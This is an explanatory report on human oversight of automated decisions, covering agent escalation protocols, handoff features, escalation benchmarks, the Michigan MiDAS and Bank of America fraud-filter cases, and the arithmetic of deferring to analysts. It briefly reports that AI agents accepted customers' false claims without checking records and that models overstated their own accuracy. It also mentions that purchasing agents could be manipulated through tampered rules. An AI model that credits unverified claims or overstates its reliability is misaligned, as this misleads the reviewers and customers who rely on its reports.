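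An agent that should not decide a case declares that it is abstaining and gives a category of reason, such as insufficient evidence, a conflict between policies or a limit on its authority. The Coordinator then escalates the case to a suitable person or group. Without the agent's message, a company may not be able to tell from its records whether the agent declined the case, crashed or ran out of time. The category also suggests a remedy. For example, an agent that often abstains for lack of evidence may need access to more records. In the camera case, the agent abstains because of a limit on its authority, which better evidence would not change.

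For smaller doubts, an agent using CHAP can send a "whisper", a short question with a fixed set of answers, a deadline and a default that applies if nobody replies. In one of the draft's examples, an internal help bot asks the human resources team whether adoptive parents get the same leave as biological parents. The team can answer "yes", "no" or "case by case", which is the default.

If an agent asks a clerk "refund or replace?" and issues a refund by default when she doesn't answer, she is on the loop, but if the default is to wait for her answer, she is in the loop. CHAP allows either default, so a company that counts whispers as human oversight should check which one it uses.

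In a CHAP handoff, one participant sends a proposal, and the Coordinator reassigns the work only after the recipient sends an acceptance. In the CHAP draft's example, the head of a support team's Asian shift passes three tickets to the European shift, with a note not to approve one of the agent's drafts because it quotes an outdated shipping policy. Here the whole European shift is the recipient and accepts the handoff, so a company that wants one named person to be responsible has to add that requirement itself.

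When a reviewer changes the agent's proposal, CHAP also records the change, the reviewer's reason and, optionally, whether the reviewer improved the wording or made a different decision. If reviewers mostly reword an agent's letters, the company should work on its templates. If they keep reversing its decisions, the agent is misreading the policy or lacks information. Shahid and colleagues caution that reviewers can also be rushed or biased, so their corrections may be wrong.

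The evidence for CHAP is technical so far. Two versions of the software, written in different programming languages, pass the same tests, which shows that the messages work but not that anyone makes better decisions. Shahid and colleagues list comparative studies as future work. They also say that CHAP does not protect against people approving things without reading them, and they let each company decide how to label facts and claims.

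### The package for the broken camera

Labelling matters because an agent can easily treat a claim as a fact. In one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, the bank's system shows that a dispute is still under review. The customer then says that the bank has approved all his disputes and asks for the money. Many agents credited it without checking. Such mistakes made up about 4% of the failures. A reviewer could make the same mistake if the summary says "camera arrived broken" without labelling this as the customer's claim.

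The marketplace's agent could send her this instead:

| Part of the package | Contents |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Who bears the loss on a $600 used camera. The agent has no authority to decide this. |
| Facts: records | The carrier collected the parcel on 3 March and delivered it on 6 March at 14:10, with no note of damage. The buyer complained at 18:30 that day. The marketplace holds the $600. |
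| Facts: what the photographs show | The buyer's three photographs show a cracked lens, an undented box and a serial number that matches the listing. The seller's photograph shows an intact camera but no serial number. Nobody has checked the photographs for editing. |
| Buyer's claim | The lens was already cracked when he opened the box. |
| Seller's claim | The camera was intact when she packed it. |
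| Not known | When the lens cracked, and how the seller packed the camera. |
| Done and promised | The agent froze the payment and told both parties that a person would answer by 9 March. It did not promise a refund. |
| Deadline | The carrier accepts damage claims until 13 March. |
| Agent's suggestion (not a decision) | Before deciding, ask both parties how the seller packed the camera. |

The photographs show a crack, but it is still only a claim that the camera arrived cracked, because the buyer had four hours in which they could have dropped it. Both parties may be telling the truth if the lens broke in transit. A summary that presented the case as one person's word against the other's would hide that possibility, and the marketplace might then miss the carrier's deadline.

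*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) also recommends labelling proposed next steps as suggestions. A label won't stop a busy reviewer from following a suggestion without thinking, so the marketplace could hide the last row until she has written down what she would do. Here the agent suggests only a question, so following it blindly will do little harm.

Suppose a reviewer named Maria accepts the case on 7 March and asks the question. The seller replies that she wrapped the camera in a sheet of newspaper. Maria decides that the seller bears the loss and records the poor packing as the reason. She tells both parties her decision and explains to the seller how to appeal. She then returns the case to the agent with instructions to send the buyer a return label and refund the $600 once the carrier has the camera. The agent does so and closes the case.

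### What Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce pass on

Companies can buy much of this ready-made. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) describes handoff features that three suppliers document. Microsoft's Copilot Studio gives the staff member the conversation history and relevant stored data. With Intercom's agent, Fin, a company can add an AI-written summary of what the agent did before the handoff. When Salesforce's Agentforce escalates an email conversation, the staff member receives the complete history and continues in the same thread.

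All three should save customers from repeating themselves, but they differ in how much the staff member has to read and how far she can check it. A complete history leaves her to separate the facts from the claims. A summary is quicker to read, but if Fin misunderstood the customer, its summary may well contain the same misunderstanding. A short package with links to the original messages and files is probably safest.

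Zhu and colleagues find that these products pass on context without testing whether the recipient has understood it. They propose a "tested handover" in which, before anyone relies on them, the people taking over explain what they are responsible for, apply what they know and identify open questions. They have worked this out only for hypothetical cases, and they mean it for teams taking over something complicated, such as a new energy technology. They admit that such checks take time and a good answer does not prove full understanding.

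A clerk with five minutes for each refund doesn't have time to take a test on every case, but the marketplace could ask Maria to type one sentence about what the buyer and seller disagree on before it shows her the decision buttons. CHAP doesn't require even that, because an acceptance only shows who has the case, not whether she has read it.

### Testing whether agents transfer the right cases

An agent can fail to transfer a case that needs a person, or transfer one that it could have finished. The best-known test of customer-service agents, *τ-bench*, measures these errors only indirectly. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built it at Sierra, which sells such agents. In the test, a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent has to follow the company's policy. One of the agent's tools transfers the customer to a human.

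Yao and colleagues score a conversation by comparing the company's database at the end with the correct result. In 2024 the best agents completed fewer than half of the tasks. The scoring is objective and takes few resources, but a transfer doesn't change the database, so an agent that rightly transfers a customer can get the same score as one that merely turns her away.

Sierra has since made the test harder. In June 2025 it released a version in which the agent and customer have to work together, for example with the agent guiding the customer through a task. Its *τ³-Bench* followed in March 2026 and added voice calls and the imaginary bank. The best agent at the bank, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks at first. Even when Shi and colleagues gave agents the right documents, the best score was 39.7%. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a later update, reports 37.4% for GPT-5.5, and the testing firm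 Artificial Analysis lists a top score of 51.3%, for Qwen3.8 Max.

These scores cover whole tasks, including many that need no transfer, so they do not measure how often agents transfer the right cases. Sierra also read the conversations and found that when customers grew frustrated, GPT-5.5 searched the bank's documents for the correct escalation procedure and the codes for transfer reasons, while weaker models continued with their original plan. This suggests that better models are also better at escalating cases, though Sierra does not report how often this happened.

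Other tests score the transfer itself. *AutoMetrics* (2025) includes a five-point scale for an airline agent's transfers. The agent gets the lowest score if it never transfers a customer when the policy requires it, and it also loses points for transferring minor problems. *SCOPE* (2026) checks whether the conversation warranted a human and whether the agent's last reply connected the customer to one. The agent passes if the two answers match. Giving the customer a phone number or a link to a help page doesn't count as a transfer, which is a good rule for companies to adopt in their own statistics.

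*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports the highest figures, for an agent that questions customers in difficulty and sends them to the right team. Its precision and recall for handoffs were each above 90%, meaning that more than nine in ten of its handoffs were warranted and that it handed over more than nine in ten of the customers who needed it. The agent could still miss nearly one in ten distressed customers who need a person. The study also relied at least partly on invented scenarios, and real customers may describe their troubles less clearly.

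In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) study the decision to escalate on its own. Eight models predicted human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic. The researchers told each model how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases, and the model then chose to act on its prediction or escalate. By the study's estimate, GPT-5-mini escalated half of its cases only when the stated accuracy fell to 53%, barely better than chance. GPT-5-nano, from the same developer, escalated half at 91%. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones. When the researchers left out the accuracy figure, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and type of case.

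Better instructions helped the models decide when to escalate. The researchers told them that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation, which makes it right to escalate whenever the chance of being correct is below 75%. GPT-5-mini chose correctly 65% of the time without this information, and 87% of the time with it and more room to reason. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, improved from 62% to 79%, but only with both changes.

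Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples raised its score to 100%, even on a kind of decision not included in its training. However, the prompt stated the accuracy, so the model only had to do the arithmetic. Without that figure, it generated its own, and its score fell to about 84%. An agent dealing with a broken camera has no such figure. The study also counts the human's decision as correct by definition, so it cannot detect cases where escalating made the outcome worse. All eight models are small or have since been surpassed by newer ones, so the exact thresholds matter less than the finding that a company has to measure them for its own model.

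None of these tests measures whether the person who receives a case can use what the agent sends. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, some simulated callers are told to refuse a transfer, which forces the agent to try something else. Callers who accept hang up as soon as the transfer begins. A company could test this with its own closed cases by giving some staff the raw conversation and others a package like Maria's. It could then compare how long they take and how often they reach the same decision as an experienced reviewer who had plenty of time.

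## Fraud findings made without an investigator: Michigan and Bank of America

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could accuse people of unemployment-benefit fraud, rule against them and start collecting the money without staff involvement. When the agency later rechecked its fraud findings, it counted those MiDAS had made alone separately from those involving staff.

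### From a mismatch to a finding of fraud

*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a suit by five claimants, describes the process in detail. MiDAS searched for discrepancies between employers' records and claimants' statements, such as pay for a week in which someone drew benefits. In other cases, an employer objected that a worker had quit, which could make her ineligible.

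Some of the mismatches arose because employers often reported wages by the quarter, while people claim benefits by the week. Where the agency had no weekly figures, it spread the quarter's wages evenly. Suppose a roofer earns $6,500 in January, loses his job, and claims benefits in February and March. Spread over the quarter's 13 weeks, his pay comes to $500 a week, so he appears to have earned wages while claiming benefits. The agency's notice to Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants, listed her wages as $733.45 in every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014.

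MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, which she had to answer within 10 days online or 14 by post. In one item, reproduced in vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, she had to answer yes or no to whether she had intentionally given false information to get benefits. On the form, the agency did not explain why it suspected her or warn that it would treat silence as fraud. According to an earlier opinion by the same district court, MiDAS reviewed claims from the previous six years, so some questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using.

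The MiDAS software could not judge intent, but if a claimant did not reply in time, it recorded that they had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Some replies led to the same finding, even when the claimant denied any intent.

The penalty was two to four times the overpayment, depending on the amount overpaid. Patti Jo Cahoo, whose former employer said she had quit, did not answer her questionnaire, and the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits plus a penalty of $28,380. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then intercepted tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took the rest from the claimant's wages.

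The agency's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, had suggested that MiDAS recommend decisions for an examiner to review. But examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the computer. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the consequences seemed too harsh. Under those conditions, examiners would probably have agreed with the computer most of the time.

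### Reversal rates with and without staff

The first results, released in December 2016, showed that the state had rechecked 22,427 fraud findings and reversed 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final count, which covered 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed.

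| Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93% figure in the headlines therefore came from an early batch. If the first row includes that whole batch, the agency reversed about 74% of the other computer-only findings.

In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud.

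The investigators may account for some of the halving in the error rate, but cases were not assigned to them at random, and they may have received the ones with better evidence. The two groups are also less distinct than the table suggests. In May 2017 the agency had counted about 28,000 findings with "some level of staff involvement", and by August that group had shrunk to 22,589.

The 44% is the more troubling figure for anyone who plans to make an automated system safe by adding a person. In the year to September 2016, judges changed 41% of the agency decisions, of all kinds, that they heard on appeal. The findings that involved an investigator did no better, even though nobody had appealed against them.

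The court's account of the individual files suggests why. Staff who decided a case applied the same logic trees as MiDAS, and those trees required a finding of fraud whenever a questionnaire went unanswered. An examiner who followed the instructions would therefore reach the same result as the computer. Automation bias could have made this worse, but the rules are enough to explain it because they left the examiner nothing to judge.

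Michelle Davison's file lists an employee's name beside every step but one in the relevant period. The agency mailed her a questionnaire in October 2014, and a notice it sent to the same address two weeks later came back as undeliverable. In December she phoned the agency with a new address. It did not resend the questionnaire, and in January 2015 it issued another finding of fraud. She won a late appeal in 2017.

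Other people's files record less work by employees. An employee entered answers that Hyon Pak had given two years earlier and opened fraud cases against him. MiDAS closed them automatically about four hours later. In Cole's two cases, employees opened the file, and the computer changed its status from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds. Employees took part in all of these cases, but they were not meaningfully in the loop because the findings did not depend on their decisions.

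### The lawsuits and the settlement

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. To settle the first federal suit, the state agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and review the findings. Michigan later passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. By August 2017, the state was refunding $20.8 million and had dropped criminal charges against 186 people (WKAR, *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*, 2017).

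Compensation took longer, and many people got none. In the federal case that Cahoo and the others brought, the trial court refused to let them represent a wider class. In June 2023, an appeals court ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* that two agency supervisors were immune. The four claimants still in the case had lost money only months or years after the agency sent its notices, and no earlier ruling had clearly established that such notices and appeals were inadequate. The court did not decide whether they were inadequate. Claims against two contractors were still open at that point.

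The state case went better for claimants. In December 2014 the agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman, who protested on time. It took his tax refund the following June, before it had dealt with his protest. In September it declared its own findings void, and it later returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held 4–3 that people could claim damages from the state for such violations of due process.

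The state settled for $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024) reports that about 3,000 people shared the money. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that the agency first estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected. One reason for the gap is a 2019 ruling that, according to Legal News, limited the class to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015.

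### Bank of America's fraud filter

Michigan was also one of 12 states whose unemployment benefits Bank of America paid on prepaid debit cards. *In the Matter of Bank of America, N.A.* (2022), an order by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes how the bank stopped investigating many disputed transactions on these cards.

Before the change, when a cardholder reported a withdrawal she had not made, the bank might compare the withdrawal's location with her address, check the cash machine's camera or contact her. Reports surged in the summer of 2020. Many came from victims of identity theft, but the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million* notes that a significant number of criminals had also obtained benefits and were filing false reports to get more.

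From 28 September 2020 the bank ran the reports through an automated filter with three indicators. If a report met any one of them, the bank concluded that no error had occurred and, for most of the next six months, froze the account. Someone who reported a theft could therefore lose access to her remaining benefits. The bank also applied the filter to past cases and took back refunds in more than 11,000 of them. In an internal presentation that September, the bank had acknowledged that identifying fraud would take a detailed review of specific accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable".

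The CFPB counted about 188,000 reports that the bank had wrongly refused on the filter's result alone. It did not say how many false reports the filter rightly stopped, so the filter's error rate is unknown. Reviewing those 188,000 reports at an hour each would have taken roughly 135 full-time staff for the eight months the filter ran. The bank would have needed more staff than that, because it could not know in advance which reports were genuine, but the work still looks manageable for a bank of that size.

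People with frozen accounts could eventually reach a human, but usually not the right one. In California, they generally had to verify their identity again with the state's employment department. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, or nearly 4,800 per employee, and in August it answered and resolved 1% of its calls. The bank met with the department dozens of times that summer but did not tell it about the filter. A cardholder in hardship could avoid going through the department only if her complaint reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer or the press. Some people went months without benefits, and some lost their homes or cars. In March 2021 the bank replaced the freezes with blocks that it could lift itself after checking the cardholder's identity.

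In July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the OCC, the national bank regulator, fined it a further $125 million (OCC, 2022, news release). Both agencies also ordered the bank to pay compensation. The bank agreed to the CFPB's order without admitting or denying the findings. The OCC ended its order in June 2026 (Hill, 2026, *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*).

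### The duty to investigate under Regulation E

The bank already had a legal duty to investigate under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and covers electronic payments from consumers' accounts. When a customer reports an error, such as a payment she did not authorise, her bank has ten business days to investigate and tell her the result. It can take 45 calendar days if it provisionally refunds the disputed sum within those ten business days. The limit rises to 90 days for some payments, including foreign ones and debit-card purchases in shops. A provisional refund means a slow investigation costs the bank money, whereas in Michigan and California the accused person bore the cost of delay.

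The customer has to report the error but doesn't have to prove it. The CFPB says the bank can reject her report only after a good-faith investigation gives it a reasonable basis for believing there was no error, and that the bank must at least review its own records. If the dispute over her liability goes to court, the Act requires the bank to prove that she authorised the payment.

The rules cited in the order do not require a person to carry out the investigation. The order forbids the bank from rejecting a report or freezing an account "solely" on the results of an automated fraud filter, and requires it to consider all relevant information. An AI agent that checked the camera footage, compared the withdrawal with the cardholder's habits and contacted her might satisfy that duty better than a clerk who only glanced at the filter's result, though the CFPB did not have to consider such a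 system in 2022.

### When the customer's own AI agent made the payment

Regulation E is much less help to a customer whose own AI agent spent the money. Suppose she gives a shopping agent her debit-card details and it buys the wrong laptop. She can report the payment as unauthorised, and the bank has to investigate. But Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the law presumes that a transfer is authorised if the customer supplied the credentials, even when the agent went beyond her wishes. She generally remains responsible until she tells the bank she has withdrawn permission, so the bank would probably decide against her.

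She has more protection with a credit card. Regulation Z, the equivalent rule for credit, also treats most agents' purchases as authorised, but it lets her dispute goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. In practice the merchant bears that loss.

Goodwin considers the legal position between customer and bank largely settled, but not the one between the customer and the company that provides the agent. In its example, an agent books a flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The customer could argue that she authorised only a ticket she could use. No statute covers this, so a court would have to look at what she asked for, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

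Card companies are filling part of the gap in different ways. *AI Agent Chargeback Liability*, a guide by Chargeflow, which sells dispute software, says Visa's October 2026 rules hold cardholders responsible for what a registered agent provider does. American Express plans to protect cardholders when an agent buys the wrong item or size, according to the Nilson Report's *Amex to Protect Cardholders Against AI Agent Errors* (2026). Agents manipulated by criminals are a harder problem, and a presumption designed for people who lend out their cards fits them badly. PYMNTS points out that such an agent could follow its rules perfectly and still buy things the user never intended, because someone had tampered with the rules.

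Goodwin advises providers to pause for the customer's approval when a merchant or amount is unusual, and to keep a record of what the customer reviewed. The record gives whoever investigates a later dispute some evidence.

### What a finding needs beyond a signal

Michigan and Bank of America both treated a fraud signal as a finding of fraud. A signal is a reason to look at a case, and it can be useful even if it is usually wrong. The state's review upheld about 15 in 100 of MiDAS's computer-only findings. At that rate, phoning every claimant first would probably have been worth the trouble, but penalising them all was indefensible.

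A finding of fraud is a conclusion about what a person did and intended. Records can show that the state paid someone too much, but they rarely show why. Kristen Mendyk, another of the claimants who sued, admitted that she had reported an incorrect amount but said it was a mistake. An investigator would have needed her explanation, or evidence such as a pattern of false reports, to decide whether she had lied.

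The accused person's account also matters because she may know something the records don't contain, such as which weeks she worked. Sending a message is not enough to get her account. If a letter comes back unopened, the address may be wrong, and the lack of a reply is not evidence of fraud.

A company or agency should need stronger evidence for actions that could do more harm. Four-fifths of what Michigan demanded from Cahoo was a penalty, which depended on intent, and the rest was repayment. The state could have requested repayments automatically, with an easy way to object, and reserved its investigators for the penalties. Likewise, a bank needs less evidence to hold one suspicious refund for a few days than to freeze a family's only income, and a platform needs less evidence to question one fare than to dismiss a driver for fraud.

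### Whether a better model would have avoided the errors

These systems were crude, and the district court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". A current model could probably detect wages that were identical to the cent for 13 weeks, interpret an explanation in a claimant's own words, and connect a missing reply with a returned letter.

How much this would have helped depends on why the findings were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the first 6,872 reversals among findings that involved staff.

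| Reason for the reversal | Share | Could a better model have avoided the error? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% | Only by declining to decide, since the weekly wages were missing |
| The claimant supplied new information when contacted | 15% | Not without contacting her |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5% | Not without waiting for it |
| There was no overpayment | 5% | Probably |
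| A hearing office sent the case back | 0.5% | Unclear |

Most of these errors came from missing information or from a policy that required staff to proceed without it. A more capable model following the same policy would have made many of the same findings. The agency's data were also faulty. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that point to a major data-import glitch, which often led MiDAS to accuse people of fraud based on incomplete information.

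The objection is stronger when applied to review capacity. Bank of America knew how to investigate disputed withdrawals but stopped because there were too many. AI agents could now do much of that work by collecting records, asking employers for weekly wages and calling claimants until someone answers. This would be a great improvement on a three-indicator filter, and perhaps on an examiner with a logic tree.

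Michigan's figures don't show whether a person should still make the final finding, because the state never compared a model with an investigator when both had the same complete file. The state's ban on computer-only findings ensures that a person takes part, but that person will add little unless she can hear from the claimant before deciding and is free to depart from the logic tree.

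## Fraud alerts: which cases to approve, block or send to an analyst

A bank with more cases than its staff can investigate, as Bank of America had in 2020, can send its analysts only the cases in which their judgement is worth the cost of their time. It can identify those cases with simple arithmetic.

A fraud model gives each payment a score. If the model is well calibrated, the bank can read the score as the probability that the payment is fraudulent. It can then approve payments with low scores, block those with high scores and send the ones in between to an analyst. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, give the example of an online shop whose analysts see perhaps 5% of purchases, the hardest ones. The analysts have no part in the other decisions, so a lot depends on where the company sets the two score limits.

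### The expected cost of each choice

Suppose a missed fraud costs the bank $400, blocking a legitimate payment costs it $40 in lost business and phone calls, and a review costs $6 in analyst time. The analyst misjudges 10% of fraudulent payments and 10% of legitimate ones. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent.

If the bank approves the payment, it loses $400 with probability p, so the expected cost is 400p. If it blocks the payment, it loses $40 with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is 40(1 − p). If it asks the analyst, it pays her $6, but she still misses one fraud in ten and wrongly blocks one legitimate payment in ten. The expected cost is therefore $6 plus a tenth of each of the other two expected costs, which is 6 + 40p + 4(1 − p), or 10 + 36p.

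The bank should choose the option that costs least. Approving and reviewing cost the same when 400p = 10 + 36p, which gives p = 10/364, or about 2.7%. Blocking and reviewing cost the same when 40(1 − p) = 10 + 36p, which gives p = 30/76, or about 39.5%. The bank should approve payments when p is below 2.7%, block them when p is above 39.5% and send the rest to the analyst.

| Probability of fraud | Approve | Block | Review | Review with a $10 charge for scarce time |
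|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **$4.00** | $39.60 | $10.36 | $20.36 |
| 5% | $20.00 | $38.00 | **$11.80** | $21.80 |
| 20% | $80.00 | $32.00 | **$17.20** | $27.20 |
| 35% | $140.00 | $26.00 | **$22.60** | $32.60 |
| 60% | $240.00 | **$16.00** | $31.60 | $41.60 |

The bold figures show the cheapest choice before the extra charge in the last column. Blocking a payment with a 60% chance of being fraudulent is cheaper than having an analyst check it, even though four in ten such payments are legitimate. On average, the analyst would save the bank $14.40 per payment by releasing most of the legitimate ones, but lose it $24 by also releasing one fraud in ten. The bank would also have to pay for her time.

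Without analysts, the bank would switch from approving to blocking when the chance of fraud reaches 9.1%. A review saves the most at that point, because approving or blocking automatically costs about $36 and a review costs about $13.

### Charging for scarce analyst time

The $6 covers the analyst's wages but not the other cases she could have reviewed in the same minutes. If 1,000 payments a day fall between the two limits and the team can examine only 600, every review displaces another one. The bank can account for this by adding a charge to each review. If the charge is $10, a review costs 20 + 36p, and the band shrinks to between about 5.5% and 26.3%. In the table, the payment with a 5% chance of fraud is now cheapest to approve, and the one with a 35% chance is now cheapest to block.

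The cases that drop out are those where a review would have saved less than $10. To find the right charge, the bank can raise it until the number of remaining cases matches its review capacity. A charge above about $23 would leave no cases to review, because no review saves more than that.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the penalty for passing a case to an expert depend on how many cases are already waiting, rather than using the same penalty in quiet and busy hours.

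*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, where the paying bank cannot reverse a transfer once it has settled. In 2025 the country's recovery scheme returned only 9% of the money in accepted fraud claims. A bank may hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, after which it goes through. The analyst is therefore on the loop, able to block the transfer only during the hold.

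The simulation compares a rule with fixed score limits to one that raises the score required for review as the queue grows. The fixed rule blocks the highest-scoring cases and sends the next highest to analysts. With six analysts, victims lost 12% of their money under the fixed rule and 22% under the queue-sensitive one, compared with 79% if the bank did nothing. With three analysts, 77% of the fixed rule's alerts expired before anyone saw them, and losses were about 32% under both rules.

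The fixed rule's early lead came from blocking some transfers without review, which the queue-sensitive rule never did. A rule that did both would follow the arithmetic above more closely, but Zeimarani and colleagues did not test one. They found that matching analysts' shifts to the busy hours cut the share of alerts that expired under the fixed rule from 52% to 2% without adding working hours. These percentages are only illustrative because they rest on assumptions about analysts' speed and accuracy, but a bank could check its own shifts against its alerts in an afternoon.

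### Learning to defer

The worked example unrealistically gives every analyst the same error rate on every kind of fraud. Zeimarani and colleagues assume that analysts catch 85% of account takeovers, in which a criminal uses someone else's account and often leaves traces such as an unfamiliar device. They assume analysts catch only 55% of scams that trick the customer into sending the money herself, which are harder to spot because she authorised the payment. For both kinds of fraud, they assume analysts wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate transfers.

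With these error rates in the worked example, the bank should review suspected takeovers when the probability of fraud is between about 2% and 33%, but suspected scams only when it is between about 3% and 15%. The analyst misses so many scams that blocking the more likely ones without review is cheaper.

Deferral means that a model hands a decision to a person who is expected to decide it better or at lower total cost. In the simplest version, the model hands over the cases it is least confident about. Leitão and colleagues point out that the person may be just as unsure about those cases. Methods known as learning to defer also predict where the person will err. If neither the model nor the analyst can judge one payment reliably, the analyst's time is better spent on another that she would probably judge correctly, even if the model is slightly more confident about that one.

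Early versions of learning to defer required every analyst's decision on every past case. Companies rarely have such records, because a team of ten analysts who all reviewed every case could handle only a tenth as many cases as it could if each case went to one analyst.

These methods also choose the best person for each case separately. If one analyst is better than her colleagues at everything, she gets every case, which is more than she can review. Leitão and colleagues argue that she should get only the hardest cases, where the others are most likely to make mistakes.

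Suppose that Ana gets 5% of easy cases and 10% of hard ones wrong, while Ben gets 6% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones wrong. They have 50 cases of each kind, and each of them can review 50 in total. If Ana could review all 100, she would make 7.5 errors on average. If she takes the hard cases and Ben takes the easy ones, they make 8 on average. If they swap, they make 22.5. Ana is also better than Ben at easy cases, but only by one percentage point, so she prevents more errors by taking the hard ones.

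### DeCCaF's two steps

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) uses a method called DeCCaF to apply this reasoning to whole teams. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

DeCCaF first trains a model of human error on past reviews, which need a decision from only one analyst per case. The model uses the details of a new case to estimate how likely a particular analyst is to decide it correctly. A separate model estimates the probability of fraud. The training of both models gives more weight to the more serious kind of mistake.

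A solver then assigns the cases. It takes a batch, such as a day's alerts, and the number of cases each analyst can handle that day, and searches for the assignment with the highest expected number of correct decisions. The workload limits are used only at this step, so a manager can change them when an analyst is ill without retraining anything.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones. About 1% of the synthetic applications were fraudulent. One model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided these alerts about equally among nine simulated analysts and an automatic classifier. Across six scenarios with different alert rates and costs, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The abstract does not specify the baseline for this average, but the detailed results imply reductions of about 9% compared with an earlier learning-to-defer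 method and 13% compared with random assignment. In one scenario, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment.

A saving of this size would be welcome, since it requires no extra staff. But the classifier had to take a tenth of the alerts however accurate it was, so the test measures how well DeCCaF distributes work within a team and provides little evidence about when a bank needs a person at all. Alves and colleagues also designed the simulated analysts so that each one's errors would cost at most 70% as much as rejecting every alert, so the test assumed that the team would do better than that.

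### FiFAR's simulated analysts

The year before, much the same group had published *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), a dataset for testing such methods. They simulated 50 fraud analysts and tried three ways of assigning cases to them in 300 scenarios, which varied in how many cases the analysts could take and how many analysts were absent. To produce an analyst's decision, they took the correct answer and reversed it with a probability that depended on the application's details and the fraud model's score. They made some analysts harsher on older applicants and others more easily swayed by the score.

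The simplest of the three methods declined the highest-scoring 5% of applications, sent the next highest to randomly chosen analysts and accepted the rest. This version of the three-way rule reduced the cost of errors by about 18% compared with the model alone. The two methods that predicted each analyst's errors did slightly worse when the team included every type of analyst. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to show which analysts tended to miss them. Predicting errors did help when everyone on the team had a simple habit, such as following the model's score.

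When cases were assigned at random, a team of analysts who relied heavily on the model's score saved about 11% compared with the model alone, while a team of standard analysts saved about 20%. The two teams were about equally accurate overall, so the difference came from which mistakes they made. Analysts with automation bias tend to err on the same cases as the model, so a bank gains little by sending them those cases.

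Simulated analysts can be useful for comparing methods, because researchers know what each one would have decided in every case. FiFAR's developers found only two public datasets with enough real decisions from identifiable people, one with 4,374 chest X-rays and the other with 1,471 tweets. But a simulated analyst makes errors according to a formula. It cannot phone the applicant or recognise a trick from last week's cases, and those abilities may be the main reasons to employ a real analyst. Alves and colleagues accept that a bank would need records of its own analysts' decisions before using such a system.

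The accuracy of real analysts also changes. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) accounts for accuracy that varies with the work a person has already done, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) accounts for accuracy that shifts over time. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method that learns who is good at which tasks while the system is running, instead of relying on old records.

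Assigning cases by skill can be unfair to the most skilled analysts. If Ana gets all the hard cases, she will make 5 errors while Ben makes 3, and a manager who looks only at error rates will conclude that Ben is better. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every analyst some randomly selected cases, so managers can compare analysts fairly and the system has fresh data to learn from.

### Labels that arrive late or never

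A bank also needs random checks to estimate the probability of fraud, which all of these methods rely on. It bases the estimate on past payments and their labels, the records of whether each payment turned out to be fraudulent. Labels often arrive late because they depend on customers' disputes and on investigations.

Leitão and colleagues point out that a shop can't learn whether a purchase it declined was fraudulent, so those purchases never get labels. If a fraud model wrongly blocks every order from a particular town, the shop may never receive the evidence that would correct the model. The analysts' decisions don't fill this gap, because analysts see only the cases between the two limits.

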